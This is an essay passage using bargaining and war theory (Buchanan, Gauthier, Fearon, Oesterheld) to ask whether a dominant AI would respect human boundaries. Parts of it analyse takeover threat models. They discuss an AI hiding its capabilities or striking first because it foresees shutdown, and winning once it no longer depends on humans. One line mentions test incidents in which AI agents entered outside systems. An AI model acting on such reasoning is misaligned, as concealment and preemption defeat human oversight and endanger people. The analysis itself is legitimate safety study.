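If A and B each grew 9, both would do better by keeping their own crops than by fighting. A could still ask for more, but Buchanan, citing Schelling, thought people in this position might well agree that each keeps what they produce, because the rule is simple and everyone knows it. The boundary between the farms would then be a focal point for ending the fight. This works only if the stronger party prefers keeping what it produces on its own side to the natural distribution.

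### From Locke's proviso to Gauthier's

In *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), John Locke argued that people can make unowned land their own by working it, provided they leave "enough, and as good" for others. This condition is called the Lockean proviso.

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) kept the condition's purpose but changed its wording. In his version, you cannot gain a permanent right to an unowned thing if people who can no longer use it freely end up worse off. For example, you may not take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever you like for the water.

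Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by Agreement*, made the proviso less strict and applied it to all dealings between people who hope to cooperate, including how they treat each other's bodies and abilities. Torek (1994), in *Liberties, Not Rights*, explains that Gauthier lets you worsen someone's position to avoid worsening your own, but not improve your own position through dealings that worsen theirs. Whether a position is better or worse depends on how that person would have done if the other had been absent.

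If B had never existed, A would grow 6. By raiding, A gets 8 and leaves B with 2 instead of 12, so A gains by making B worse off. The proviso forbids this and makes the disagreement point (6, 12). Working together adds 6, which they split equally. Gauthier's own bargaining rule, based on how much each party concedes, gives the same equal split here.

| Where bargaining starts | Without cooperation | Working together |
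|---|---|---|
| What each could seize | A 8, B 2 | A 15, B 9 |
| What the proviso allows | A 6, B 12 | A 9, B 15 |

The neighbours, their skills and the total harvest are the same in both rows, but changing the starting point exactly reverses their shares.

The proviso allows some crossings that a rule of respecting boundaries would forbid. In one of Gauthier's examples, you live upstream from me and dump your waste in the river. The waste crosses my boundary without my consent, but if we have no other dealings, you have not broken the proviso, because you are no better off than you would be if I did not exist.

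The proviso also lets people take things without consent if they fully compensate the owner. Suppose B has a cartload of grain worth 4 to B and 7 to A. If A takes it and leaves goods worth 4 to B, B is no worse off and A keeps the whole gain of 3. If A needed B's consent, B could hold out for some of that gain.

### Will anyone keep a coerced bargain?

Gauthier's main argument against Buchanan is about whether the parties will keep their agreement. In his story of masters and slaves, the masters spend a great deal on forcing the slaves to work, and the slaves suffer from the force. One master proposes that both sides would gain if the masters freed the slaves and the slaves went on serving voluntarily. The slaves accept because this is better than being beaten. Once free, however, they have no reason to go on serving.

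The blog post *24. Morals by Agreement* (2009) quotes Gauthier's summary of the argument: if you seize what I have made and then offer me a deal, "I may be compelled to accept, but I will not voluntarily comply." For much the same reason, he rejects Nash's threats as a starting point for bargaining.

Gauthier also thinks the threat behind such a bargain is unreal, because a return to the natural distribution would benefit no one. Both neighbours do prefer the bargain, which gives A 12 and B 6, to fighting, which gives A 8 and B 2. But if B stops paying and keeps all 12 that it grows, A is left with 6 and can get 8 by going back to fighting. A's threat is therefore real, and B does better to pay, since that leaves it with 6 rather than 2.

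Buchanan's own figures have the same feature. His two parties get 19 and 7 if both respect the agreed rights, and 9 and 2 if neither does. If only the second party breaks the agreement, the first gets 3 but can raise this to 9 by retaliating.

The bargain fails if disarming also removes A's advantage. Suppose A has sold its weapons, so that a new fight would be even. Each would spend 4.5 on fighting and end up with 4.5, which is less than the 6 that A gets by leaving B alone. B can therefore stop paying. The masters are in this position if they have dismissed their overseers and cannot easily recapture the people they freed. If A is cautious, it will stay armed, and some of the waste the bargain was meant to end will continue.

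Buchanan did not expect people to keep the bargain voluntarily either, except in small groups. In a large group, each person can gain by breaking the rules without affecting what the others do. He thought this was true of any assignment of rights, however people arrived at it, and that the parties would therefore set up enforcement when they made their contract. So he could agree that the freed slaves would stop serving, but reply that people who had made a fair bargain would need policing too.

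The part of Gauthier's argument that survives is the claim that a bargain from a fair starting point should need less policing. Most of List's dictators showed restraint towards earned money, which gives this claim some support.

### Why would the stronger party accept the proviso?

Gauthier holds that accepting the proviso is rational only if you expect to gain from cooperating with the people it protects. A would get 9 from cooperating under the proviso and 8 from fighting, so A would accept the proviso if B would not cooperate otherwise. If the neighbours could grow only 20 together instead of 24, A would get 7 under the proviso and would prefer to fight. In this example, A has a reason to accept the proviso only if their joint harvest would be at least 22. A party that needs little from others, as a dominant AI might, could easily have no such reason.

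Even when cooperation is valuable enough, A prefers the 15 it gets from Buchanan's starting point. Gauthier answers that B should be the kind of person who keeps fair agreements and refuses unfair ones, a disposition he calls narrow compliance. In his view, people who accept any deal that improves their present situation invite others to prey on them first and bargain afterwards.

But A can also adopt a policy of refusal. If both insist on 15, they go on fighting and get 8 and 2. Each would have got 9 by accepting the other's terms, so A loses only 1 by refusing, while B, the weaker party, loses 7. B's refusal would be more effective if A had many possible partners like B and knew they would all refuse.

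Critics therefore suspect that Gauthier's starting point is a moral judgement he has not argued for. Lehning, in *Right Constraints?*, quotes his statement that fair procedures produce an impartial outcome "only from an impartial initial position". That is a good reason for someone who already wants an impartial outcome, but A wants as much grain as possible. Lehning also points out that rights are the basis for agreement in Gauthier's theory, whereas in Buchanan's they are what people agree on.

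Gauthier replies that the bargainers are equally rational, so none can expect others to accept terms they would not accept themselves. This argument works well when two people divide a surplus from equal positions. But a stronger party, A, could reply that it would accept poor terms if it were as weak as B.

Buchanan had raised a similar difficulty in 1975. Locke's followers give special status to the arrangement in which all keep what they produce, but Buchanan saw nothing to distinguish it, before any contract, from other ways of dividing things. A self-interested person who does better by raiding will agree to it only in return for a payment. Buchanan allowed that people may have an inner resistance to theft, in which case they would leave each other's crops alone even without a contract, and the natural distribution would be what each had produced. But this resistance has to be shown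 from evidence about people, because the usual economic assumptions do not imply it.

Comparing A's position to a world without B also creates a problem. So far, A grows less because it is a worse farmer. Suppose instead that they are equally skilled, but B reached the better land first. Without B, A would have farmed that land and grown 12. Torek argues that the proviso here lets the displaced party take part of the other's crop without compensation, since this only restores what they would have had. A could therefore take 6 from B, leaving A with 12 and B with 6. If they then worked together, they would get 15 and 9, the same as when they bargained from the natural distribution.

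In a more elaborate example from Torek, I grow maize on rich soil that you would otherwise have used. You cannot eat maize, so you take my crop, burn it and spread the ash on your own poorer land to grow wheat. You are no better off than you would have been without me, so by Gauthier's test you have done nothing wrong. If Torek is right, the proviso protects much less of what people produce than Gauthier thought.

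### Starting from present arrangements

The economist Ken Binmore rejects both starting points in *Game Theory and the Social Contract* (two volumes, 1994 and 1998). He treats current behavior as the state of nature, because nobody can return to a time before society existed and people who cannot agree on a reform will carry on as before. He also assumes that no outside power can enforce a social contract. A new arrangement must therefore be an equilibrium, which rules out a proviso that people would have to follow against their own interests.

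Suppose that by an old custom B gives 4 a year to A, and nobody fights. A now has 10 and B has 8. If they split the gain from working together equally, A will have 13 and B will have 11. Binmore thinks people have evolved norms of fairness for choosing among equilibria, and he models these norms as a bargain behind a veil of ignorance, so he would not simply assume an equal split.

Both neighbours can observe the present arrangement, but they could easily disagree about who would win a fight or what A would have grown in a world without B. When people already respect existing boundaries, Binmore's starting point is also the closest to the default that Critch proposes. But the present arrangement may have begun with A's raids, in which case B will start every later bargain in a worse position because of them.

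### What people hold when there is no law

Buchanan's first agreement is possible because fighting is wasteful. *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) models a society without this waste, where everyone knows who is stronger than whom and stronger people can take anything from weaker ones at no loss to themselves. A jungle equilibrium is a division of goods in which nobody wants anything they are able to take.

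Suppose three people want three houses and each can live in only one. The strongest takes the house they like best, the second strongest takes whichever of the other two they prefer, and the weakest gets the last. This outcome is on the Pareto frontier. Economists often praise markets for having the same property, and Piccione and Rubinstein wanted to show how little we can conclude from it about whether an arrangement is good.

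Their result depends on people having limited appetites, because otherwise the strongest person would take everything. Houba, Luttens and Weikard (2017), in *Pareto efficiency in the jungle*, found that other equilibria appear if the assumptions about preferences and consumption are slightly looser. In some of these, people could still gain from gifts or voluntary trade.

In the jungle, the strong can take from the weak without effort or loss, so they gain nothing by disarming and have no reason to make Buchanan's contract. His argument therefore applies only to parties who can hurt or at least delay each other.

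Another problem is that the stronger party may choose what to seize with the later bargain in mind. *Equilibrium in the Jungle Edgeworth Box* (Houba and Luttens, 2025) gives an example with two goods, say grain and wool, and 4 units of each. The stronger party can seize some of these goods by force, and the two parties can then trade. Both like to have some of each good.

If the stronger party were only seizing things to use, it would take 2 units of grain and about 2.67 of wool. If it could also dictate the terms of trade afterwards, it would do better to take 1 unit of grain and all 4 of wool. It likes this bundle less, but the weaker party is left with 3 units of grain and no wool, and is desperate to trade. After trading, the stronger party has 3.25 units of each good and the weaker party has 0.75 of each. If the weaker party could dictate the terms instead, the stronger party would seize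 what it most wanted to use and end up with about 2.31 units of each good.

Buchanan describes the natural distribution as settling before anyone bargains. That isn't true if the parties expect to bargain, because what they seize then depends on how they expect to trade. The example also supports Gauthier's worry that people will prey on others to improve their terms.

Relative strength might even determine how the parties divide the surplus. In *Endogenous bargaining power*, Esteban and Sákovics consider two siblings who have inherited ten euros. If they went to court, the lawyers would take seven and the siblings would get two and one. Nash's solution gives each sibling half of the seven saved by avoiding court, for totals of 5.5 and 4.5. Esteban and Sákovics object that if the siblings disagreed about the seven, they could go to court over that too, with similar results. Their own solution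 therefore gives the siblings about 6.67 and 3.33, the same two-to-one ratio as in court. By the same rule, the farmers, who get 8 and 2 from fighting, would divide the 24 into 19.2 for A and 4.8 for B.

### Gold on nobody's land

The economist John Umbeck looked for a natural distribution in the California gold rush. Miners began to arrive in 1848, when the United States was taking over the territory from Mexico. The American military governor had abolished the Mexican mining laws, and Congress passed no general mining law until 1866. The miners, many of whom carried guns, formed districts with their own rules about how much ground each person could claim.

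Umbeck argued that miners would accept a rule only if it gave them about as much as they could have held by force. Guns made most men roughly equal in a fight, so claims in a district should have been roughly equal in value, with smaller plots on richer ground. He found that the rules broadly fitted this prediction and that the miners rarely used violence against each other.

However, equal claims are weak evidence that force determined the shares. An equal division is also an obvious focal point, and people who thought all miners had the same right to the gold would have chosen it too. The treatment of outsiders is better evidence. American miners drove many Mexican, Chilean, Chinese and Native Californian miners off good ground. They needed the gold as much as the Americans did and were often more skilled at mining it, but they could muster less force. We would expect this if people bargained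 from the natural distribution, and it is hard to reconcile with the proviso.

In *Order Without Law?* (2005), Karen Clay and Gavin Wright also question how secure the claims were. They argue that the district rules protected people who wanted to take over a claim as well as people who held one. Miners had to keep working a claim or lose it, and disputes were common. A miner who owned a claim might also try to take over someone else's, and so had reasons to favour rules that protected owners and rules that protected claimants.

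In some models, holdings become more secure over time without any law. Houba and Luttens describe a 2006 model by Catherine Hafer in which people fight over land and farm it. Existing landholders gradually gain an advantage, even though attackers and defenders fight equally well and everyone starts in the same position. Something like respect for possession could therefore develop from a struggle that began without boundaries.

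### Who gets what nobody holds?

The neighbours could have the same problem with the unfenced meadow between their farms. Suppose the meadow is worth 10 to them if they fence it and look after it, but only 3 to each if both graze it freely, because their sheep eat the grass too quickly.

By Buchanan's reasoning, A and B would divide the meadow according to how a fight would end. A fights twice as effectively as B, so A would capture two-thirds of it. If they avoided the fight and equally split what they would have lost by fighting, A would still get two-thirds. Buchanan suggests that hunting grounds in Labrador may have acquired boundaries in this way. French traders had raised the price of beaver skins, so land that had been plentiful became scarce. The tribes fought over it, or expected to, and could agree on territories once they knew what each could hold. He offers this account as a conjecture.

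Gauthier gives the example of Eve, who lives on an island that several families use in common. She wants part of it for herself so that she can farm it intensively. She may have it if the others will do at least as well on the remaining land as they did when everyone shared the whole island. They may also gain by trading with her.

Gauthier's rule would let the first neighbour to build a fence on the meadow enclose 70 per cent of it. The other would still get 3 from the rest, as before, and the one with the fence would get 7. The entire gain from ending the overgrazing therefore goes to whichever of A and B is quicker, whereas Buchanan's rule favours the stronger neighbour.

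Gauthier compares each party's situation here with common use, not with a world in which the other party is absent. If B had never existed, A would have had the whole meadow. A could therefore take all of it without being better off than in B's absence, and B could do the same without being better off than in A's. Torek makes the same point about Buchanan's good that falls from the sky. If some of it lands on your head, then without you it would have landed on the ground and I would have found it. Taking it from you therefore leaves me no better off than if you had never existed.

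Torek also denies that Eve gets a boundary that others must respect. If someone takes part of her crop but fully compensates her for her work and her planned use of it, she is no worse off, so the proviso has not protected her right to refuse. Her boundary then holds only if others choose to respect it.

So neither starting point gives A and B a boundary on the meadow that predates their competition for it. The old ditch could still serve as a focal point, even though A could take more by force and whoever fenced the meadow first could claim more under the proviso.

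## Would a much stronger party, such as a dominant AI, accept boundaries as the default?

In the neighbours' fights so far, A has been only twice as effective as B. A dominant AI could have a far greater advantage over people, and even in simple models, boundaries stop holding when the parties are too unequal.

### How strong is too strong?

In the Hawk–Dove game, let the territory again be worth V = 4 and let the loser of a fight bear a cost of C = 6. A Bourgeois owner always fights. An intruder that wins with probability p can expect

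pV − (1 − p)C

from attacking, and nothing from leaving. Attacking loses 1 on average at even odds, as before, and pays only once p is above C/(V + C), which is 0.6 here. An intruder that wins nine fights in ten gains 3 on average.

The owner can make the same calculation. If the intruder's chance of winning is above 0.6, an owner who resists loses more than 2 on average and would do better to walk away, so the territory may change hands without a fight. If the intruder's chance is below 0.4, the owner gains by fighting whatever the convention is. So the convention makes a difference only when the intruder's chance is between 0.4 and 0.6.

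A more dangerous fight widens that range. If the harm from losing were 36, an intruder would need to win more than nine times in ten for fighting to be worthwhile. But an intruder that is certain to win won't be deterred, however harmful losing would be.

The winner of a fight can also lose something by fighting. Suppose that A and B have harvested 20 together and agreed to divide it 11 and 9, based on what each could earn behind its own fence. If they fight over the harvest instead, A wins all 20 with probability 0.9, but whoever wins, A loses 3 and B loses 1 in the fight. A can expect 18 − 3 = 15 from fighting, and B can expect 2 − 1 = 1. Both therefore prefer peace only if A gets between 15 and 19, and the agreed 11 is too low.

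Where they settle within that range depends on the bargaining rule. If the fight is an outside option, A gets 15 and B gets 5. If it is the disagreement point, an equal split of the saving gives A 17 and B 3. Esteban and Sákovics divide the saving according to strength too, which would give A 18.75 and B 1.25. All three outcomes are peaceful, and B's fence doesn't affect any of them.

### Peace on the stronger side's terms

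This way of analysing a conflict comes from Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Fearon asked why states fight when both could save the cost of fighting by agreeing at once to whatever division they expect a war to produce. If A wins with probability p, and the costs of war are cA and cB as fractions of what is at stake, both sides prefer peace whenever A's share is between

p − cA and p + cB

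There is a range of settlements that both sides prefer to war as long as war causes losses, the sides can divide the prize, and neither likes gambling for its own sake.

The range of shares for A that both neighbours would accept depends on A's chance of winning a war. It is 7 to 11 when the odds are even, and 15 to 19 when A wins nine times in ten. A's boundary-based share of 11 is acceptable to both only while A's chance of winning is between 50 and 70 per cent. A weak party can therefore be quite safe from war and still lose nearly everything, because the terms depend on what each party could take, as in Buchanan's natural distribution.

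Fearon gives two main reasons why wars still happen. One is that each side knows things about its own strength that it has an incentive to hide or exaggerate. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan knew more about both armies, but it could not prove this by telling the Russians how it planned to win, because that would have spoiled the plan.

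An AI could be in Japan's position, since showing people how it would break into their networks would help them close the gaps. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein expects such information failures to be especially likely between humans and AI systems of roughly human ability, because people find AI capabilities hard to measure and AI reasoning hard to interpret.

Fearon's other reason is that the sides may be unable to commit to a deal. He compares some states to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight face to face, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings don't help, because the victim cannot retaliate.

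Suppose that A wins 90 per cent of the time if it attacks first, but only 65 per cent if B does. A could expect 18 − 3 = 15 from a surprise attack and B could expect 7 − 1 = 6, so each needs at least that much to refrain from attacking. The harvest is only 20, so no division keeps both of them peaceful, even though a fight would waste 4. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often rule out every agreement. He thinks they more often narrow the range of agreements both sides would accept, and other problems can then eliminate what remains. Salib and Goldstein's prisoner's dilemma between humans and AI is the extreme case of a first-strike advantage.

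Fearon also considers disputes over things that seem impossible to divide, such as a throne. The power to switch off an AI might seem indivisible too, because people either have it or they don't. In principle, the parties could still settle such a dispute by drawing lots or making payments. Powell (2006) argues that these disputes are really commitment problems. A lottery over the off-switch, for example, would work only if the loser honoured the result.

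### When one side is getting stronger

A growing power has particular trouble making promises. Suppose A and B will share three yearly harvests of 20, and the winner of a fight takes that year's harvest and all later ones. The odds are even this year, but from next year A will win 90 per cent of the time. The costs of fighting are 3 and 1, as before.

If B fights now, it can expect half of 60, minus 1, which is 29. If it waits, a fight next year over the remaining 40 would be worth only 3 to B, so A will have no reason to offer more than that for the last two years. Even if A gave B all of this year's harvest, B would end up with only 23, so it fights now.

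Both would have preferred to take 10 each every year. That would give B 30 instead of 29, and A 30 instead of the 27 it can expect from fighting now. But B already knows that next year A could get 33 by fighting and only 20 by keeping its word.

B attacks here to avoid the peace it would later have to accept, even if it does not fear a later attack. Fearon sees a similar motive in 1914, when German leaders worried about Russia's growing power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to the promise once it was stronger. Fearon does not think this motive caused the war by itself.

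With AI, people would probably be the side in decline. They might shut down or restrict a system that has done no harm because they expect poor terms from its successors. An AI that foresees this has a reason to act first or hide how capable it is. Goldstein argues that AI capabilities could rise quickly and in jumps, which would make the problem worse than it usually is between states.

Concessions can also shift power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, partly because Finnish leaders believed that Stalin would use the advantage to demand more. Similarly, an AI that receives computing power or access to laboratories in a deal may be able to bargain for more later.

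In Fearon's model, a rising state may gain by giving up or limiting the sources of its new strength, if that persuades others not to attack it. Goldstein likewise proposes capping improvements in AI capabilities and measuring them better. Both are easier to arrange before the AI is dominant.

Goldstein also expects people and AI to lack focal points for limiting a war. Esteban and Sákovics note that countries at war often agree tacitly to spare civilian targets or keep the fighting near a border. It is much less obvious where fighting should stop when one side's software runs in the other side's data centres.

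### Treaties and battles in North America

In their 1994 article "Raid or Trade?", the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney applied similar reasoning to a real case of growing inequality, asking why settlers and Native Americans sometimes bargained over land and sometimes fought for it. As The American Conservative explains their model, violence becomes more likely when fighting gets easier, such as when one side acquires better weapons. Bargaining becomes more likely when it gets easier, such as when other tribes recognise a tribe's claim to its land.

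According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Raid or Trade?*, a summary of the article, treaties were frequent and battles rare until about 1830, and warfare later became the usual way of settling disputes. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* reports that treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and after the Civil War battles increased sharply while treaties ceased.

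Anderson and McChesney put much of the blame on the standing army. Settlers who wanted land once had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia, so they had good reason to negotiate. Once the federal government kept a permanent army in the West, taxpayers and soldiers bore most of the cost of fighting. *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*, a polemical essay that blames federal policy for most frontier violence, also quotes their point that professional soldiers can gain from a war that leaves the population as a whole worse off. In the neighbours' case, if somebody else bore A's cost of 3, A would demand at least 18 of the 20 instead of 15.

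The counts cannot show how much the army mattered, because the settler population was also growing quickly and railways were raising demand for land. Congress ended treaty-making by law in 1871, partly because the House of Representatives wanted more say, so the absence of treaties after that date is not simply a sign that raiding had become easier.

Treaties are also not always voluntary. *Settler Colonialism, Coercion and Activism* (2020) objects that relations were often coercive even when they stopped short of war. The Encyclopedia of the Great Plains describes early treaties as a practical alternative for colonial powers that could not defeat the tribes. But it says buyers later often obtained consent only through fraud and duress, as in the Lakotas' surrender of the Black Hills in 1877.

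The wording of US treaties with American Indians is more informative than their number. Spirling (2014), in *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, describes a computer analysis that placed about 600 of them, dating from 1784 to 1911, on a scale from less to more harsh. The terms began to worsen in the 1820s, as the United States grew more powerful and the tribes weaker, and the reform of 1871 made little difference. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, likewise concludes that the government used its military strength to lower the prices it paid for land.

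In the 1820s and 1830s, treaties still far outnumbered battles, but their terms were already getting harsher. We would expect this from Fearon's range, since peace can last while the terms follow the balance of power. The harshness of a treaty's language is only a rough measure of what each tribe lost, but Wood's result about prices supports the same conclusion.

Signed agreements did not always hold either. In 1851 and 1852 federal officials signed 18 treaties with Native nations in California. The Senate refused to ratify them, and the nations lost their land without receiving the reservations they had been promised.

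The history gives us reason to worry about unequal power, but we cannot predict from it how an AI would behave. An AI might need people less than the settlers needed their trading partners. However, developers can try to train an AI to respect people's land, which nobody had done with the settlers and the tribes' land.

### What could make a stronger AI hold back?

The evaluation organisation METR (August 2026) and Anthropic (September 2026) reported on AI agents that had entered real outside systems during tests. The incidents involved no bargaining, so they are not evidence of what an AI would accept if talks failed, and for now we have to rely mostly on argument.

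A expects 15 from fighting over the harvest, and will settle for 11 only if something lowers that figure by at least 4. Losing 7 in the fight instead of 3 would be enough. A war might wreck the power stations and chip factories that an AI depends on, so the AI could lose a great deal even if it won.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They do not expect a struggle that would do the AI much harm, because they think it could rely on people until it had built its own infrastructure and then win by means people had not foreseen. If they are right, the prospect of a destructive war protects people only while the AI still depends on what the war would destroy.

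Doubt about winning could also lead a stronger party to accept a boundary. A would accept 11 if it put its chance of victory at 70 per cent or less. But this works only if the party takes the chance of losing seriously, and the Russians of 1904 did not. An AI that expects to grow stronger can also wait until it is more certain of winning. So if an AI behaves well while it is still unsure of its strength, that is weak evidence of how it would behave later.

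Trade can reduce what A would win by fighting. Suppose A still needs B's help to produce the harvest. If A could get only 12 from both farms without B, fighting would be worth 0.9 × 12 − 3 = 7.8, which is less than the 11 it gets without fighting. A would fight only if it could produce more than about 15.6 alone.

The contract and property rights that Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems are also meant to enable trade. They accept that a contract not to destroy each other would be useless, because a side that had been destroyed could not sue. But courts can enforce smaller exchanges, such as computing power in return for a cure for a cancer. They also doubt that threats of punishment would work without these rights, since an AI that already expects to be shut down has little more to lose.

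They think people could stay useful even to an AI that is better than them at every task, because of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI can earn 100 an hour from research, and a person can only repair machines, at half the AI's speed. Every hour the person spends on repairs saves the AI half an hour, in which it can earn 50. The AI would gain by paying the person anything less than 50 an hour.

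This depends on the AI's time being scarce. If it could run another copy of itself for 2 an hour, the copy could do the person's hour of repairs in half an hour, at a cost of 1, and the AI would not pay the person more than 1 for the same work. Yudkowsky points out that comparative advantage did not save horses when cars replaced them. A person who can earn only 1 an hour may be unable to buy food, and the land that feeds them may be worth more to the AI than their work.

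Trade also protects workers better than it protects their property. If B's labour is valuable but B cannot defend its farm, A could take the farm and then hire B to work on it. Trade protects the farm too only if A expects that taking it would make B work less well or make other owners stop dealing with A.

Giving AI systems legal rights could make matters worse if the rights came too late or were too broad. An AI that can own property can accumulate it, and may become strong enough not to need the courts. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that catastrophic conflict could still arise in many ways, and suggest that imposing legal duties on AI systems as well could reduce the risk further.

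### Would the AIs' law include people?

The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that people should rely on law. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he asks how you would choose a country to live in. You would care much more about whether you could prosper there and whether its people kept theft and violence in check than about how they answered a survey on values. As long as robots are about as capable as people, Hanson wants them to be productive partners who obey the law.

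Once robots are vastly more capable than people, people would be more like retirees, with savings to spend but little work to offer. Their safety would depend on property rights. If robots kept the peace with people through the same law they used among themselves, Hanson expects that human savings could buy "a comfortable if not central place" in a very rich world. *Seek Peace, Not Values* adds that modest savings and secure property could ensure that many descendants survive, even if richer parties outbid them for the best sea views.

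The argument is strongest if no AI can rob people without alarming other AIs. Suppose many AIs of different strengths rely on the same system of property. An exception that lets the strong take from the weak would worry every AI except the strongest, so those AIs might prefer a rule with no exceptions.

Yudkowsky, Soares and others reply that AIs could keep the peace among themselves while excluding only humans, rather than weak parties in general. A rule that protects every AI and no human is about as clear as one that protects everyone, and even the weakest AI would know that it was protected. American law gives this reply some support, because it carefully protected settlers' titles to land while the government was taking that land from Native nations.

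The comparison with retirement has a similar weakness. Workers have a selfish reason to respect pensions because they hope to retire one day, much as Grafen's young animals can expect to grow old. An AI lacks this reason to respect human boundaries because it does not expect to become human.

One commenter on Hanson's post wrote that a single dominant power could cheat whatever the law said, so the law would have to prevent such a power from arising. That case matters most here, because a lone AI has no other AIs to keep the peace with. Another commenter asked why we would not also give robots other good values if we can build them to value obeying the law. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* makes the related point that an AI that wanted people to have what they want would in principle be far better for them than one that merely traded with them.

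Researchers have since questioned whether property would be enough even if nobody broke the law. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that states and markets serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. As AI replaces these, the institutions that enforce human property rights may have less and less reason to do so. Mohseni's point about rising prices applies even if enforcement continues, although people with large investments in the AI economy might benefit from the same growth.

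### Who else is watching?

A stronger party may also leave others alone because of how third parties will react. If A expects to lose at least 4 in future dealings by robbing B, it will accept 11 now. Other farmers might refuse to trade with a thief, or an alliance might drive A out.

Onlookers will do this only if they think they could be next or have some other reason to care about B. AIs that see another AI take human property might conclude that it threatens humans but not other AIs. Native nations had more bargaining power while Britain, France or Spain, which had their own interests in North America, might side with them against the United States. When those empires withdrew, the nations lost potential allies.

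The weaker side can also try to build a reputation for being hard to subdue. Fearon suggests that a small country may fight a war it expects to lose for this reason, and gives the example of Finland against the Soviet Union. This can deter an opponent that will face many such countries, or that must govern the one it conquers. But it does little against an opponent that needs to win only once and has no use for the survivors.

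A dominant AI might also leave some resources to humans in case a future successor, or a distant civilization it has not met, one day judges it by how it treated weaker parties. This reason holds only if the AI thinks such a judge is likely enough and expects the judge to care about humans in particular. Acausal reasons for restraint, which require no contact with the judge, demand even more of the AI's reasoning.

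### When the default holds

These reasons can be enough together even if none is enough alone. Suppose that A puts its chance of winning at 80 per cent, could get only 18 without B's help, and would lose 4 by fighting. A can then expect 0.8 × 18 − 4 = 10.4 from fighting, so it prefers the boundary-based share of 11. With only one of these changes, A would still have done better by fighting.

A dominant AI, as party A, could be certain to win, fight at no cost and not need B. Fighting would then bring it the full 20. For A to accept the boundary anyway, something outside the fight must be worth at least 9 to it. A could want to avoid a reaction from other powers that are strong enough to hurt it and think B's boundary is worth defending, or it could simply want to leave B alone.

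B also has to believe that whatever restrains A will last. If B expects the restraint to disappear next year, B may attack this year, while it still has a chance.

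## Could civilizations that never meet share a norm of respecting boundaries?

In the cases so far, the stronger party could reach the weaker one, and somebody nearby might react. Two civilizations too far apart to exchange a signal can't trade with, threaten or punish each other. Some decision theorists think they could cooperate anyway, and Critch thinks they would probably agree to respect boundaries.

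### Playing against a near-copy

In the prisoners' dilemma, defecting gets you 1 more whatever the other player does, because you get 3 instead of 2 if they cooperate and 1 instead of 0 if they defect. But suppose the other player is an exact copy of you in an identical room. The copy will do whatever you do, so you will get 2 if you cooperate and 1 if you defect.

A near-copy will probably choose as you do. If it does so with probability q, you average 2q by cooperating and 3 − 2q by defecting, so cooperating is better when q is above three-quarters.

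Douglas Hofstadter named this kind of reasoning superrationality in 1983. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) applies it to a universe large enough to contain many civilizations. In a game Oesterheld adapts from Hofstadter, 20 people who think alike receive the same letter, which lets each of them either give $2 to each of the others or take $5. If all of them give, each gets $38, and if all of them take, each gets $5.

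Many philosophers reject the argument for giving. Causal decision theorists hold that you should consider only what your choice causes, and your choice doesn't affect the copy. Evidential decision theorists also consider what you can infer about the copy from your choice. Oesterheld cites a survey in which about 30 per cent of professional philosophers gave the causal answer to the best-known puzzle of this type, and about 20 per cent gave the other.

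A causal decision theorist who expects to be copied tomorrow has a reason to commit today to cooperating, because the copies will inherit the commitment. This reason doesn't apply to distant civilizations, because they are not copies of anything we could change beforehand.

The argument also fails if you already know what the others will do. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker, nearly always right about these games, who tells you that 18 of the other 19 players will take the $5. Your own choice then gives you almost no new evidence about theirs, so you might as well take the money. Oesterheld thinks people on Earth usually know too much about each other for superrationality to matter much. Civilizations that can't observe each other don't have this problem.

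### A billion strangers

Suppose a civilization that cares only about reducing suffering has almost eliminated it nearby. It can either reduce suffering by 1 more unit or produce 100 units of things that others value, such as art and science. Far away, a civilization that cares only about art can either produce 1 more unit of art or reduce suffering by 100 units. If they reason alike, each does better by helping with the other's goal. Oesterheld points out in *Invitation to comment on a draft on multiverse-wide cooperation* that neither needs to check what the other did, just as you don't need to check what a copy of you did.

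The resemblance can be slight if there are enough civilizations. In Oesterheld's example, if you cooperate, each of a billion others is one percentage point more likely to cooperate, so you can expect 10 million more of them to do so.

These civilizations have to think alike about decisions but want different things. If a civilization's choices are evidence only about near-copies of itself, it has nothing to trade, because the copies already share its goals. The civilizations also have to care about what happens in places they will never see.

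Restraint towards a weaker neighbour could work in the same way. Suppose a strong civilization can raid its neighbour and get 8, leaving it with nothing, or hold back and get 6, which is 2 less, leaving it with 4. If holding back is also evidence that 10 million other strong civilizations hold back, the total in each of their regions rises from 8 to 10. Holding back is then worthwhile if the strong civilization values a unit elsewhere at more than a ten-millionth of a unit of its own. If it cares only about its own region, this evidence gives it no reason to hold back, however many distant civilizations there are.

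Oesterheld notes that you can't use this reasoning to exempt yourself. A player called Dennis might like the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis", but the other players have equally good reasons to exempt themselves. However, a rule that lets the strong take from the weak doesn't name anyone, so strong civilizations that care little about weak ones elsewhere could all adopt it.

Oesterheld argues that all the cooperators should maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions. That could favour crossing a boundary whenever others would gain more than the owner lost. He doesn't recommend respecting boundaries as such, so anyone who expects a boundary norm needs a further argument.

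### Norms instead of deals

In *Acausal normalcy*, Critch starts from a familiar story about trade without contact. One civilization values animal welfare and another values beautiful paperclips. Each simulates the other to find out what the other would do in return for a favour, and acts accordingly.

Critch thinks simulating each other is an inefficient way for civilizations to reach agreement, because a faithful simulation of the other civilization must include its simulation of you, and so on. Each could instead write out an argument about what the other will do. One reader doubted that civilizations would stop simulating altogether, since a mixture of the two methods might work best. Another suspected that only a perfect simulation would work for arbitrary partners.

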